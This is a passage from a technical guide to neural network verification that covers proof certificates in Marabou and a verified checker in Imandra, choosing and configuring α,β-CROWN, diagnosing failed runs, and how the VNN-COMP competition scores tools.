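A real run may tighten bounds thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead store one vector of weights for each variable's current lower bound and another for its current upper bound. When a bound changes, Marabou rewrites that bound's vector in terms of the bounds that hold at the start of the case, so memory use does not grow with the number of changes.

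Some deductions about ReLU neurons are not weighted sums of equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5 too. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, with a proof of the first bound and the name of the rule that gives the second. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

#### Learning from a contradiction

The weights also show which splits a contradiction depends on. In the second leaf above, the calculation uses the fact that z2 is off, but not that z1 is on. This means z2 cannot be off whether z1 is on or off, so a solver could rule out that case everywhere else in the tree. Isac and colleagues proposed using certificates this way, and *PICID* (2025) develops the idea as "proof-driven clause learning". The cuts that BICCOS derives for α,β-CROWN have a similar purpose. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition according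 to Ladner and colleagues, also learns from conflicts, using techniques from general-purpose logic solvers.

### What certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be unsat. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 each. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. However, they had to turn off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with Marabou with all its methods enabled is probably more than 5.7%.

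The check failed for 77 leaves across 16 of the 113 queries, probably because of rounding errors. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose constraint solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, and it proved each one unsat in under 20 seconds. So all of Marabou's answers were right, even though some of its proofs had errors. Using cvc5 only for these leaves seems sensible, since general-purpose solvers are far too slow for whole networks but can handle a few difficult leaves.

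Certificates can be very large, because they reproduce the whole search tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making them smaller.

### A checker with its own proof

The original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it could have its own bugs or rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a replacement written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

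They tested it on two sets of small networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions and one that controls a robot:

| | Collision prediction | Robot control |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates under 5 MB, which they checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time to solve the query (s) | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| Average time in the C++ checker (s) | 0.003 | 0.03 |
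| Average time in the Imandra checker (s) | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou had taken to solve the queries, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures that make proofs easier but slow the checker down. Certificate size is also a concern, since 33 of the 213 certificates for a network with only 32 neurons exceeded the 5 MB cut-off.

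The theorem does not yet cover the ReLU lemmas. The Imandra checker can process them, but nobody had proved that part correct, so the researchers turned the lemmas off in Marabou for these tests. They consider the lemmas essential for larger queries, so for now the most trustworthy version of the checker applies only to fairly easy problems.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A checked certificate removes the need to trust Marabou's search, which is most of the program. It proves that a particular system of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints has no solution, but not that this system correctly represents the network and the property.

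Marabou reads the ONNX file, simplifies the query and tightens the initial bounds before proof production starts. A bug at this stage could produce a valid certificate for the wrong query. Suppose the limit on y in the worked query were 1.5, so that the correct answer is sat. If a bug gave a1 and a2 upper bounds of 0.5 instead of 2, the largest value of a1 + a2 − y would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the checker would accept a one-leaf proof of unsat. Recomputing the initial bounds with a separate program would catch this particular error. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof to cover the step from the specification to the constraints.

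Preprocessing can also settle a query before there is anything to certify, as it did for some of the queries in the Imandra tests. The same would probably happen with the worked query if you set `produceProofs` in the script above.

The certificate also assumes exact real arithmetic, and an attacker may be able to exploit the deployed network's rounding. Vehicle's "proof cache" stores the verifier's answer with fingerprints of the network and data files. It can therefore detect changes to those files, but it does not check the verifier's reasoning or solve any of these problems.

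### Choosing between Marabou and α,β-CROWN

| | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | CPU | GPU or CPU |
| Gurobi licence | optional | required for some benchmarks |
| Certificates | ReLU, leaky ReLU, max, sign, absolute value and "or" constraints | none mentioned in its 2026 competition entry |
| Latest competition ranking | third of 8 (2024) | first of 13 (2026) |

The evidence suggests that α,β-CROWN is faster than Marabou. In the 2023 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 721 instances. Marabou came second and solved 594, more than any other tool without GPU support. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the gap, especially on larger networks, and in 2024 they listed GPU support as future work.

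Marabou last appeared in the VNN-COMP rankings in 2024, when it came third in the regular track with 751.0 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,200.0 and PyRAT with 1,000.8, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). PyRAT, like Marabou, ran without a GPU that year, so hardware does not fully explain Marabou's position. Marabou's entry may have been out of date, since it lists the same version of the code as the previous year's entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Marabou is not among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), or among the thirteen ranked in 2026.

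Speed is not a reason to choose Marabou, even for small networks. On the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2024, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances within the limit of about two minutes per instance, while Marabou solved 179.

The organisers also counted 403 of Marabou's results in 2024 as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. This figure is a weak measure of soundness because it mixes wrong answers with badly reported ones. The α,β-CROWN team discovered a more serious problem with Marabou's results on vision transformers. For these networks, the competition version of Marabou passed the query to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when counterexamples were expected. Brix and colleagues say that Marabou's developers were looking into it. Certificates could not have caught this error, because Marabou cannot produce proofs for softmax or products of variables, and these networks contain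 both.

The choice of verifier also depends on the functions in the network. Marabou can split rounding and clipping into cases, and researchers have used this to verify networks that run on integer arithmetic, but it cannot certify the results. It refines its approximation of sigmoid and tanh step by step, and for softmax and products it has only bounds and relaxations. For networks that rely on such functions, α,β-CROWN is the better starting point because it has branch and bound for general nonlinearities.

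Marabou's flexible constraints are a weaker reason to choose it than they once were. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express queries about several networks or hidden values, and α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark in 2026, including those that existed only in the new format. Marabou remains a good choice for a small piecewise-linear network when others must be able to check the result, or when the query needs constraints that the standard formats cannot express. For most other queries, it makes sense to start with α,β-CROWN. If an unsat answer is important enough to need a certificate, one can then run the same query in Marabou, which has to solve it from scratch.

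## Configuring α,β-CROWN and diagnosing failed runs

α,β-CROWN has dozens of settings, and values that work well for one network can make another run out of memory or time. Users normally keep them in a YAML file, a plain-text format of nested names and values. Python and MATLAB users can set most of the same options from code. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the options that its 2026 MATLAB interface supports, and the defaults below come from that list unless another source is named.

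These settings are fairly safe to experiment with. Apart from the numerical tolerances, they affect how tight the bounds are and how quickly the search runs, so a bad choice should lead to a timeout or an "unknown" rather than a false proof.

### One run from start to finish

The Python interface that Li and colleagues describe is the quickest way to try a small query. This script checks the worked network, with `net` as the PyTorch model:

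```python
from abcrown import (ABCrownSolver, ConfigBuilder,
                     IOConstraints, input_vars, output_vars)

x, y = input_vars(2), output_vars(1)
cfg = ConfigBuilder.from_defaults().set("bab/timeout", 60)
solver = ABCrownSolver(net, x, y, config=cfg)

query = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x,
    output_vars=y,
    input_constraints=(x >= [-1.0, -1.0]) & (x <= [1.0, 1.0]),
    output_constraints=(y[0] < 2.5))
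print(solver.verify(constraints=query).status)
```

The output constraint in this script states the property to prove, whereas a VNN-LIB file states its violation, so copying the last line of the VNN-LIB query into the script makes the verifier try to prove the violation. The interface accepts only < and > for outputs, not ≤ or ≥. The status is "verified" for unsat, "falsified" for sat, and "unknown" otherwise.

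#### Loading the model

The model must return a single tensor, so a model with several outputs has to join them. Its inputs need a leading batch dimension, which the model must leave unchanged because the verifier uses it to process many subproblems at once. If the network comes from an ONNX file, it is best to compare its outputs with the original model's before configuring the verifier.

#### The attack

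By default, α,β-CROWN first runs a gradient attack from 64 random starting points, with 100 steps each. The default step size is one eighth of the width of the input range, so the attack can cross the whole region in eight steps. Using more starting points (`pgd_restarts`) gives the attack more chances to find a counterexample but delays the proof when none exists.

The attack usually finds the counterexamples that exist, at least on image benchmarks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested α,β-CROWN on four sets of CIFAR and TinyImageNet queries, with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters. The attack settled every sat instance before branch and bound began. If the attack finds no counterexample for a similar query and the run then times out, the property probably holds and the bounds are too loose to prove it. This is only a guide to which settings to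 change, since even strong attacks can miss counterexamples.

#### The first bounds

`bound_prop_method` sets how the initial bounds are computed. The options include `ibp` for intervals, `crown-ibp` for intervals in the hidden layers and a backward pass from the outputs, `crown` for full backward passes, and `alpha-crown` for optimised slopes. Tighter methods need more time and memory. Setting `bab/max_iterations` to 1 in Python skips all refinement and returns the plain CROWN bound, which is y ≤ 3 for the worked network.

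The `conv_mode` setting controls how α,β-CROWN handles convolutions. The default, `patches`, is efficient but does not support every architecture. The alternative, `matrix`, supports more architectures but is slower.

#### Optimised bounds

α-CROWN then adjusts the slopes for up to 100 steps, and it stops early after 10 steps without improvement. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2% per step, so it falls to 13% of its starting value by step 100. If you double the number of steps without changing the decay, the rate ends below 2% and the extra steps do very little. MathWorks therefore suggests a decay factor of 0.99 for longer runs, which brings the rate to 13% at step 200 instead.

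`share_alphas` makes some neurons share slopes, which saves memory but loosens the bounds. It is off by default.

For people who call the underlying library directly, auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* gives a default learning rate of 0.5 for the slopes, five times the verifier's.

#### Branch and bound

If the property is still undecided, the verifier starts splitting. `batch_size` sets how many subproblems it splits at once. A larger batch makes better use of the GPU until memory runs out.

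α,β-CROWN optimises α and β for up to 50 steps on each subproblem. With fewer steps, it can process more subproblems in the same time, but their bounds are looser. In the worked network, on the branch where both neurons are on, each β must rise from 0 to 1 for the lower bound on y to reach its exact value of 0. With the Adam optimiser and the default learning rate of 0.05, each β reaches 0.46 after 10 steps, which gives a bound of −1.09. After 25 steps, each β reaches 0.99 and the bound is −0.02.

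The default rule for choosing which neuron to split is `kfsb`, a variant of filtered smart branching that MathWorks describes as a balance of accuracy and speed. `babsr` is faster but chooses worse splits, and `fsb` is the most accurate and the slowest. The `candidates` setting controls how many neurons `kfsb` and `fsb` test before each split. If `input_split/enable` is true, the verifier splits the input region instead of the neurons.

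Cutting planes are off by default. They help most on image classifiers that branch and bound almost solves, and they waste time on easy queries. The MATLAB list has no options for cuts, so enabling them requires the YAML file.

For small networks, users can configure α,β-CROWN to replace its usual search with a mixed-integer solver, which requires a Gurobi licence. Experiment code from ADA Research, a group that studies automated algorithm design, sets the number of parallel solvers to the number of processor cores.

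The search ends when no subproblem is left, when it finds a counterexample, or when it reaches the time limit. These are the defaults for the settings that users change most often:

| Stage | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | `pgd_order` | before the bounds |
| | `pgd_restarts`, `pgd_steps` | 64, 100 |
| Optimised bounds | α iterations | 100 |
| | α learning rate | 0.1 |
| | `share_alphas` | off |
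| Branch and bound | `batch_size` | 64 |
| | α and β iterations | 50 |
| | α and β learning rates | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| | branching `method` | `kfsb` |
| | `candidates` | 3 |
| | `input_split/enable` | off |
| | `timeout` | 360 seconds (Li and colleagues) |

### An ACAS Xu configuration, line by line

The α,β-CROWN team used the following settings for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks in the 2023 competition, as MathWorks reproduces them:

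```yaml
general:
  enable_incomplete_verification: False
  loss_reduction_func: max
solver:
  batch_size: 1000
  bound_prop_method: crown
  beta-crown:
    iteration: 10
  alpha-crown:
    iteration: 10
    share_alphas: True
bab:
  branching:
    method: naive
    candidates: 3
    input_split:
      enable: True
      enhanced_branching_method: sb
      sb_coeff_thresh: 0.01
      enhanced_bound_prop_method: alpha-crown
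      enhanced_bound_patience: 20   # seconds
      attack_patience: 80           # seconds
attack:
  pgd_order: after
  pgd_restarts: 10000
```

Nearly all of these choices follow from the networks having only five inputs. That makes splitting the inputs practical, so the file sets `input_split/enable` to true.

**`enable_incomplete_verification: False`** skips the separate bounding pass before the search. The regions are often too large for a single pass to prove the property, and input splitting changes every hidden neuron's range, so carefully optimised bounds on the whole region would be of little use.

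**`loss_reduction_func: max`** controls how the verifier combines several bounds into one number. It has to be `min` for MathWorks' sign-flipped version of the networks.

**`batch_size: 1000`** is about sixteen times the default. The networks are so small that a GPU can hold many more subproblems than for an image classifier.

**`bound_prop_method: crown`** uses CROWN without optimising the slopes. On such small networks, splitting a box again is usually faster than spending many steps tightening its bound.

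**The two `iteration` lines and `share_alphas: True`** keep optimisation short when the verifier uses it. The β setting probably has little effect, since β enforces neuron splits and this search splits inputs. Alberti's *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files* added an older copy of the file to the CAISAR platform. In that copy the sharing option is named `share_slopes`, so a file that worked with one version of the verifier may need edits for another.

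**`method: naive`** always halves the widest input range. `candidates: 3` has no effect here, because only the neuron-splitting rules `fsb` and `kfsb` use it.

**`enhanced_branching_method: sb`** switches to smart branching if the query is still open after 20 seconds. Smart branching multiplies the width of each input range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and splits the input with the largest product. In the worked network, the upper bound on y is x1 + 2, so x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0. Smart branching halves x1 twice, which gives the three-leaf proof from the earlier discussion of input splitting. The naive rule, if it breaks ties in favour of x1, halves x1 once and then halves x2, which is now wider. This leaves two boxes with an upper bound of exactly 2.5. The bound must be below 2.5, so both boxes need another split and the proof takes five leaves.

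**`sb_coeff_thresh: 0.01`** replaces very small coefficients with 0.01, so smart branching can still choose the affected inputs if their ranges are wide enough. In the worked example, the score of x2 becomes 0.02.

**`enhanced_bound_prop_method: alpha-crown`** also takes effect after 20 seconds, when the verifier starts optimising the slopes.

`attack_patience: 80` starts a gradient attack during the search after 80 seconds, and `pgd_order: after` postpones the main attack. With five inputs, 10,000 attack restarts are feasible. The search also checks each box for counterexamples.

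The two waiting times fit the competition's limit of about two minutes per ACAS Xu instance. With a limit of 15 seconds, neither switch would happen, so users who change the time limit should change these values too. If the file leaves them out, they default to 10^8 seconds, or about three years.

#### Why a CIFAR ResNet needs different settings

Image classifiers have too many inputs for input splitting, so the defaults suit a CIFAR ResNet much better than the ACAS Xu file does.

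| | ACAS Xu | Starting point for a CIFAR ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| What to split | inputs | neurons |
| Bounds before the search | skipped | α-CROWN, 100 steps |
| Bounds during the search | plain CROWN, α-CROWN after 20 s | β-CROWN, 50 steps |
| Batch size | 1,000 | 64, then as many as memory allows |
| Choice of split | widest range, then smart branching | `kfsb` |
| Attack | late, 10,000 restarts | first, 64 restarts |

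On the ResNet, it is worth spending more time optimising the initial bounds because neuron splitting reuses most of them in every subproblem, so a hundred optimisation steps at the start can tighten thousands of later bounds.

Networks with other nonlinear functions may need even more optimisation. GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml*, for the electricity-grid benchmark, uses 200 steps for α and raises the early-stopping limit to 200, which effectively disables early stopping. It also tests 200 branching candidates instead of 3. These settings suit a benchmark with only 23 instances whose bounds involve sines and products, but would be excessive for ACAS Xu.

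The best starting point is usually the configuration for the most similar competition benchmark, which can then be changed. In 2026, VNN-COMP asked teams to summarise in their tool papers any settings that differ between benchmark categories. The α,β-CROWN team also publishes its competition code, but Ladner and colleagues report that the team advises using the main version for anything except reproducing competition results.

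### When a run fails

Before changing anything, fix the random seed with `general/seed` and choose a few representative queries, including some that already work. The `deterministic` option makes runs easier to reproduce but slower. The most common problems have fairly distinctive symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely causes | First things to try |
|---|---|---|
| Out of memory before splitting starts | wide convolutional layers, many classes bounded together | bound fewer outputs at once, then share slopes |
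| Out of memory during splitting | too many subproblems in a batch | halve `batch_size` |
| Bounds never improve | too few steps, badly chosen learning rate, or the limit of the relaxation | one long run on one query, then more splitting |
| Subproblems multiply without progress | weak splits, wrong kind of splitting, or a property that barely holds | compare splitting rules, then add cuts |
| Unsupported operator | an unusual layer or an untidy ONNX export | simplify or rewrite the operation |
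| Sat with no valid counterexample | rounding, a tolerance, or a conversion error | run the input in ONNX Runtime |
| "Unknown" almost at once | no complete search is enabled | check `complete_verifier` and `max_iterations` |

#### Out of memory

Reducing `batch_size` helps only if the run fails during branch and bound. If computing the initial bounds exhausts the memory, it is better to start with remedies that don't loosen the bounds. `prune_after_crown` drops the classes that plain CROWN has ruled out before α-CROWN starts. In a ten-class problem, if CROWN settles seven of the nine comparisons, α-CROWN optimises only the other two. `label_batch_size` limits how many comparisons α-CROWN handles together (32 by default), which matters on datasets with 100 or 200 classes. The batch size for CROWN defaults to 10^9, so it is effectively unlimited unless the user lowers it.

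If these are not enough, the next options are `share_alphas` and then `crown-ibp`, which save more memory but loosen the bounds. Another option is to split the computation across two GPUs, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

#### Bounds that never improve

A bound can stop improving because the optimiser is performing poorly or because the relaxation cannot give a tighter bound. To tell which, you can run a single query with several times as many steps and a slower learning-rate decay. If the bound improves, the original settings stopped the optimisation too soon. If it jumps up and down, the learning rate is probably too high.

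If nothing changes, the relaxation is probably limiting the bound, as with the worked network's upper bound of 3, and the query needs splitting or a cut instead of more optimisation.

#### Subproblems that multiply without progress

If the verifier splits n subproblems into 2n children and settles a fraction p of them, the number of undecided subproblems changes by n(1 − 2p), so it falls only when p is above one half. With a batch of 1,000 and 40% settled, the number grows by 200 each round. Growth is normal early in a run, when most bounds are still loose, but p should rise as the search gets deeper.

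The worst remaining bound gives a rough idea of how long the search might take. If the bound has to rise by 3 and each split raises it by about 0.1, the tree could be 30 levels deep. A full tree would then have about a billion leaves, which would take about a week at the roughly 1,800 branches per second that β-CROWN reached in its 2021 experiments. This estimate is pessimistic because real trees are uneven and many branches close early, but it shows when doubling the time limit won't help.

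A stronger splitting rule, such as `fsb`, is the next thing to try. For a network with few inputs, input splitting may work better, unless the property only just holds, as y ≤ 2 does in the worked network. If the highest output the attack finds is 1.9999 and the limit is 2, the margin is tiny, and a slightly weaker limit may be much easier to prove.

#### Unsupported operators

Li and colleagues list the main operators that α,β-CROWN supports, including basic arithmetic, convolutions, matrix products, common activation functions and several trigonometric functions. Users can often rewrite an unsupported operation in terms of these. For example, SiLU(x) equals x multiplied by sigmoid(x). The rewritten model computes the same function, but the verifier relaxes the sigmoid and the product separately, so its bounds may be looser than those from a rule designed for SiLU.

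Sometimes the problem is how the export represents an operation, rather than the operation itself. The ml4acopf file above sets an ONNX optimisation flag that modifies the graph during loading. If the error comes from a convolution, setting `conv_mode` to `matrix` may fix it.

#### Sat with no valid counterexample

The first step is to run the reported input through ONNX Runtime and check both the input and output constraints. If the output clearly satisfies the property, the verifier and ONNX Runtime are probably computing different functions, which suggests a conversion error. If the output falls just short of violating the property, the likely cause is rounding or an attack tolerance. The ml4acopf configuration sets `attack_tolerance` to 0.0001 and turns on an option to check outputs with ONNX Runtime.

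A counterexample can also fail because of rounding in its input. In 32-bit floating point, the number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so an attack that moves an input to an upper limit of 0.1 may return a point slightly outside the region. The 2026 competition allowed no tolerance on inputs, so even an error this small could invalidate a counterexample. Running the attack on a slightly smaller region avoids the problem. α,β-CROWN can also run in 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower but makes these errors much smaller.

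### Evidence on tuning, portfolios and early stopping

In competitions, developers can see the benchmarks in advance and choose settings for each one. Most users run a verifier with its default settings. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers this way on 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

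König concludes that the best verifiers complement one another, and that none is consistently the best. On networks with the tanh activation, the contrast is striking:

| Tanh networks, radius 0.012 | MNIST, solved of 600 | CIFAR-10, solved of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 556 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB (GPU) | 319 | 497 |

VeriNet solved far more of the MNIST queries than the two GPU verifiers combined, but none of the CIFAR-10 queries. The GPU verifiers solved 497 CIFAR-10 queries, of which 494 were sat, so their advantage there came almost entirely from finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN has since gained branch and bound for such activations, so the gap on MNIST may well be smaller now. König also found complementary strengths in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

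These results support using a portfolio, running several verifiers or configurations on the same query and taking the first decisive answer. CPU and GPU tools combine well because they need different hardware. Many CPU verifiers can run one query per core, while a GPU verifier normally uses the whole GPU for a single query. Letting the other runs finish can also expose errors, because if one returns sat and another returns unsat for the same query, at least one tool has made a mistake.

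Automated configuration tries many combinations of settings on a set of training queries, then tests the best one on new queries. Researchers first applied it to the mixed-integer solvers inside older verifiers. Kaulen and Hoos applied it to α,β-CROWN itself in "Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN", at the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. Testing 50 configurations on 100 queries with the default time limit could take 500 hours on one GPU, so the search makes most sense for someone with thousands of similar queries to run.

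Stopping hopeless runs early also saves time. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict, from the progress of the search, whether the verifier will finish in its remaining time, and ends the run if the model predicts it won't. This cut total running time by 64% on average while certifying a comparable number of instances. If the model wrongly predicts a timeout, you lose an answer the verifier would have found, but stopping early cannot make an unsat answer wrong. Early stopping is therefore low-risk for large experiments, but less attractive when one particular query matters.

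NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, claim that their verifier needs no tuning. It placed fourth in 2026, so it is competitive, but a competition with published benchmarks is not a good test of whether it needs tuning. A better test would compare NeuralSAT with α,β-CROWN at default settings on networks that neither team had seen.

Many queries need neither tuning nor branch and bound. SuperSimple, a baseline from RWTH Aachen that does no branching and ran without a GPU, solved 1,551 of the 3,618 instances (43%) in the 2026 competition, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Its success varied strongly between benchmarks, so a quick first pass is a better guide to a particular network than the overall rate. MathWorks ran α,β-CROWN's attack and plain CROWN on 20 images of handwritten digits, with branch and bound turned off. This run proved 4 robust, found counterexamples for 13 and left 3 undecided.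 In a case like this, only the undecided queries are worth the effort of tuning.

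## How the annual competition scores tools

Much of the evidence on which verifier works best comes from VNN-COMP. Its organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines, which makes the results easier to compare than those in separate papers, where each team picks its own benchmarks. But each tool's overall score combines thousands of answers, and it partly depends on factors that have little to do with how well the tool would handle a new network.

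### What entrants supply

Tool developers submit three scripts to VNN-COMP. The first installs the tool, including any licences. The second prepares for an instance, for example by converting the network to another format. The third runs the tool and writes its answer to a file, with a counterexample if the answer is sat.

Anyone can propose a benchmark without entering a tool. Proposers supply ONNX networks, VNN-LIB properties and a list of instances. If the worked query were a benchmark, its list would need only one line, with the network, the property and the time limit in seconds:

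```
onnx/worked.onnx,vnnlib/worked.vnnlib,60
```

Proposers also supply a script that generates new instances from a random seed. In an image benchmark, a new seed normally picks different test images for the same networks. Teams tune their tools on one set of instances and must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final set. This prevents teams from tuning to individual images, but they can still tune to the networks.

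The schedule leaves little time to support an unfamiliar network. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the tools' scripts.

### Machines, time limits and tracks

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same. The first has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, the second has 8 virtual processors and a GPU with 16 GB of memory, and the third has 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the price as about three dollars an hour in 2022. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the machine with the 24 GB GPU, and the other three used the one without a GPU.

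The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, so ACAS Xu has a limit of 116 seconds for each of its 186 instances. The organisers make exceptions. In 2026, the limits total 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for ml4acopf. The total across all 30 benchmarks was 147.5 hours, so a tool that timed out on every instance would cost about $440 to run once at the 2022 price.

Some tools take several seconds to start. The organisers measure this delay on trivial networks and adjust each tool's time limits to compensate. In 2026 the delay ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales. Without the correction, ACT would lose more than half of the 20 seconds allowed for each instance of safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers.

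In 2025, VNN-COMP gave each tool team one ballot to vote on which benchmarks would count most. Benchmarks backed by at least half of the teams form the regular track, which determines the official ranking. Other benchmarks with at least one vote form the extended track, which has its own ranking. In 2026 there were 24 regular and six extended benchmarks.

### From answers to a ranking

A correct sat or unsat earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. One mistake therefore cancels fifteen correct answers. The 2026 results on ACAS Xu show how much this matters:

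| Tool | Solved, of 186 | Penalties | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | 186 | 0 | 1,860 | 100.0 |
| nnenum | 183 | 1 | 1,680 | 90.3 |
| SobolBox | 157 | 0 | 1,570 | 84.4 |
| ACT | 178 | 3 | 1,330 | 71.5 |

ACT earned 1,780 points for its correct answers and lost 450 for three wrong ones. To get the benchmark score, the organisers divide a tool's points by the highest total any tool achieved and multiply by 100. ACT would have scored 95.7 without the penalties, but with them it finished behind SobolBox, which solved 21 fewer instances.

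A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores. Every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has. For a tool without penalties, one of the 12 instances in cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, was worth 8.3 points, while one of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP was worth 0.09.

These were the top seven tools in the regular track, where the maximum score was 2,400:

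| Place | Tool | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track with the maximum score of 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers built it with an AI coding assistant.

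Penalties probably decided third place. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT solved 963 instances but received 86 penalties, which brought its total to −3,270 points, and the organisers count a negative total as a score of zero. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. The 86 penalties were not necessarily all for false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. Agate finished last with a score of zero and 955 penalties. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

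### Winners and rule changes since 2020

α,β-CROWN has won every edition with a ranking, each time with a different runner-up:

| Year | Runner-up | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no ranking | teams ran tools on their own computers |
| 2021 | VeriNet | cloud machines, standard file formats, 100-point penalty |
| 2022 | MN-BaB | automated runs, compulsory random instances, new rule for disagreements |
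| 2023 | Marabou | penalty raised to 150 points |
| 2024 | PyRAT | two tracks, no bonus for speed |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT | short papers by entrants |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | VNN-LIB 2.0, stricter counterexample checks, open evaluation platform |

In 2021, the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote, so several tools with the same bug could outvote a correct one. Since 2022, a tool that answers sat has had to supply a valid counterexample or receive the penalty.

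The 2021 rules also gave only one point for a counterexample that a simple attack could find. That reduction lasted one year, and these counterexamples now earn the full 10 points. A tool can earn a large share of the sat points with a standard gradient attack alone. SuperSimple, the baseline tool, uses no other method to search for counterexamples, and it found 1,007 in the 2026 regular track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN.

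Speed affects scores less than it once did. In 2021, the fastest tool on each instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one. Brix and colleagues report that the 2024 competition dropped this bonus, so a tool earns the same points whether it answers after one second or just before the time limit.

Scores from different years are not comparable because each benchmark is scored relative to that year's best tool. α,β-CROWN scored 1566.9 out of 1,600 in 2025 and 2344.0 out of 2,400 in 2026, about 98% of the maximum both times. This percentage could stay the same even if every verifier became twice as good.

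### Breadth, tuning and home advantage

The ranking favours tools that support many kinds of network, as Brix and colleagues acknowledge in their review of the first three years. Bright finished seventh in 2026 because it scored on only 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 11, its scores total about 1,000, slightly more than PyRAT's 995. For someone with an ordinary convolutional ReLU network, the results on similar benchmarks are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

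Teams may use different settings for each benchmark. Seed-based instances don't prevent teams from tuning their settings to ACAS Xu, because its networks and properties are the same every year. The scores are useful for comparing algorithms, but König's experiments with default settings are a better guide for a new user.

Entrants also write many of the benchmarks. At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came from teams that entered a tool, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven. Those seven don't seem to be the reason α,β-CROWN won. It scored 100 on each of the other 17, and its total on the seven was slightly lower than Vibecheck's (643.9 against 646.1).

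Using benchmarks from competing teams may affect the ranking more among lower-placed tools. PyRAT averaged 54 on the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks and 84 on the other 17. Those seven may suit α,β-CROWN's methods, or they may be harder.

Some organisers have a related conflict of interest. Six of the nine who wrote the 2026 report were also on teams that entered tools, although none was on the winning team. The networks, scripts and result files are public, so outsiders can at least check the outcome.

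### Easy benchmarks and filtered instances

Many benchmarks no longer separate the best tools. Nine tools solved every LinearizeNN instance in 2026, and seven solved every instance of a benchmark on aircraft maintenance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so first place depended on the other 11. More than half of the 65-point gap between the two tools came from a traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

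SuperSimple helps identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of the 150 instances in a malware-classification benchmark, which suggests that this benchmark is one of them. Relusplitter is meant to address the same problem by rewriting old networks into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its instances.

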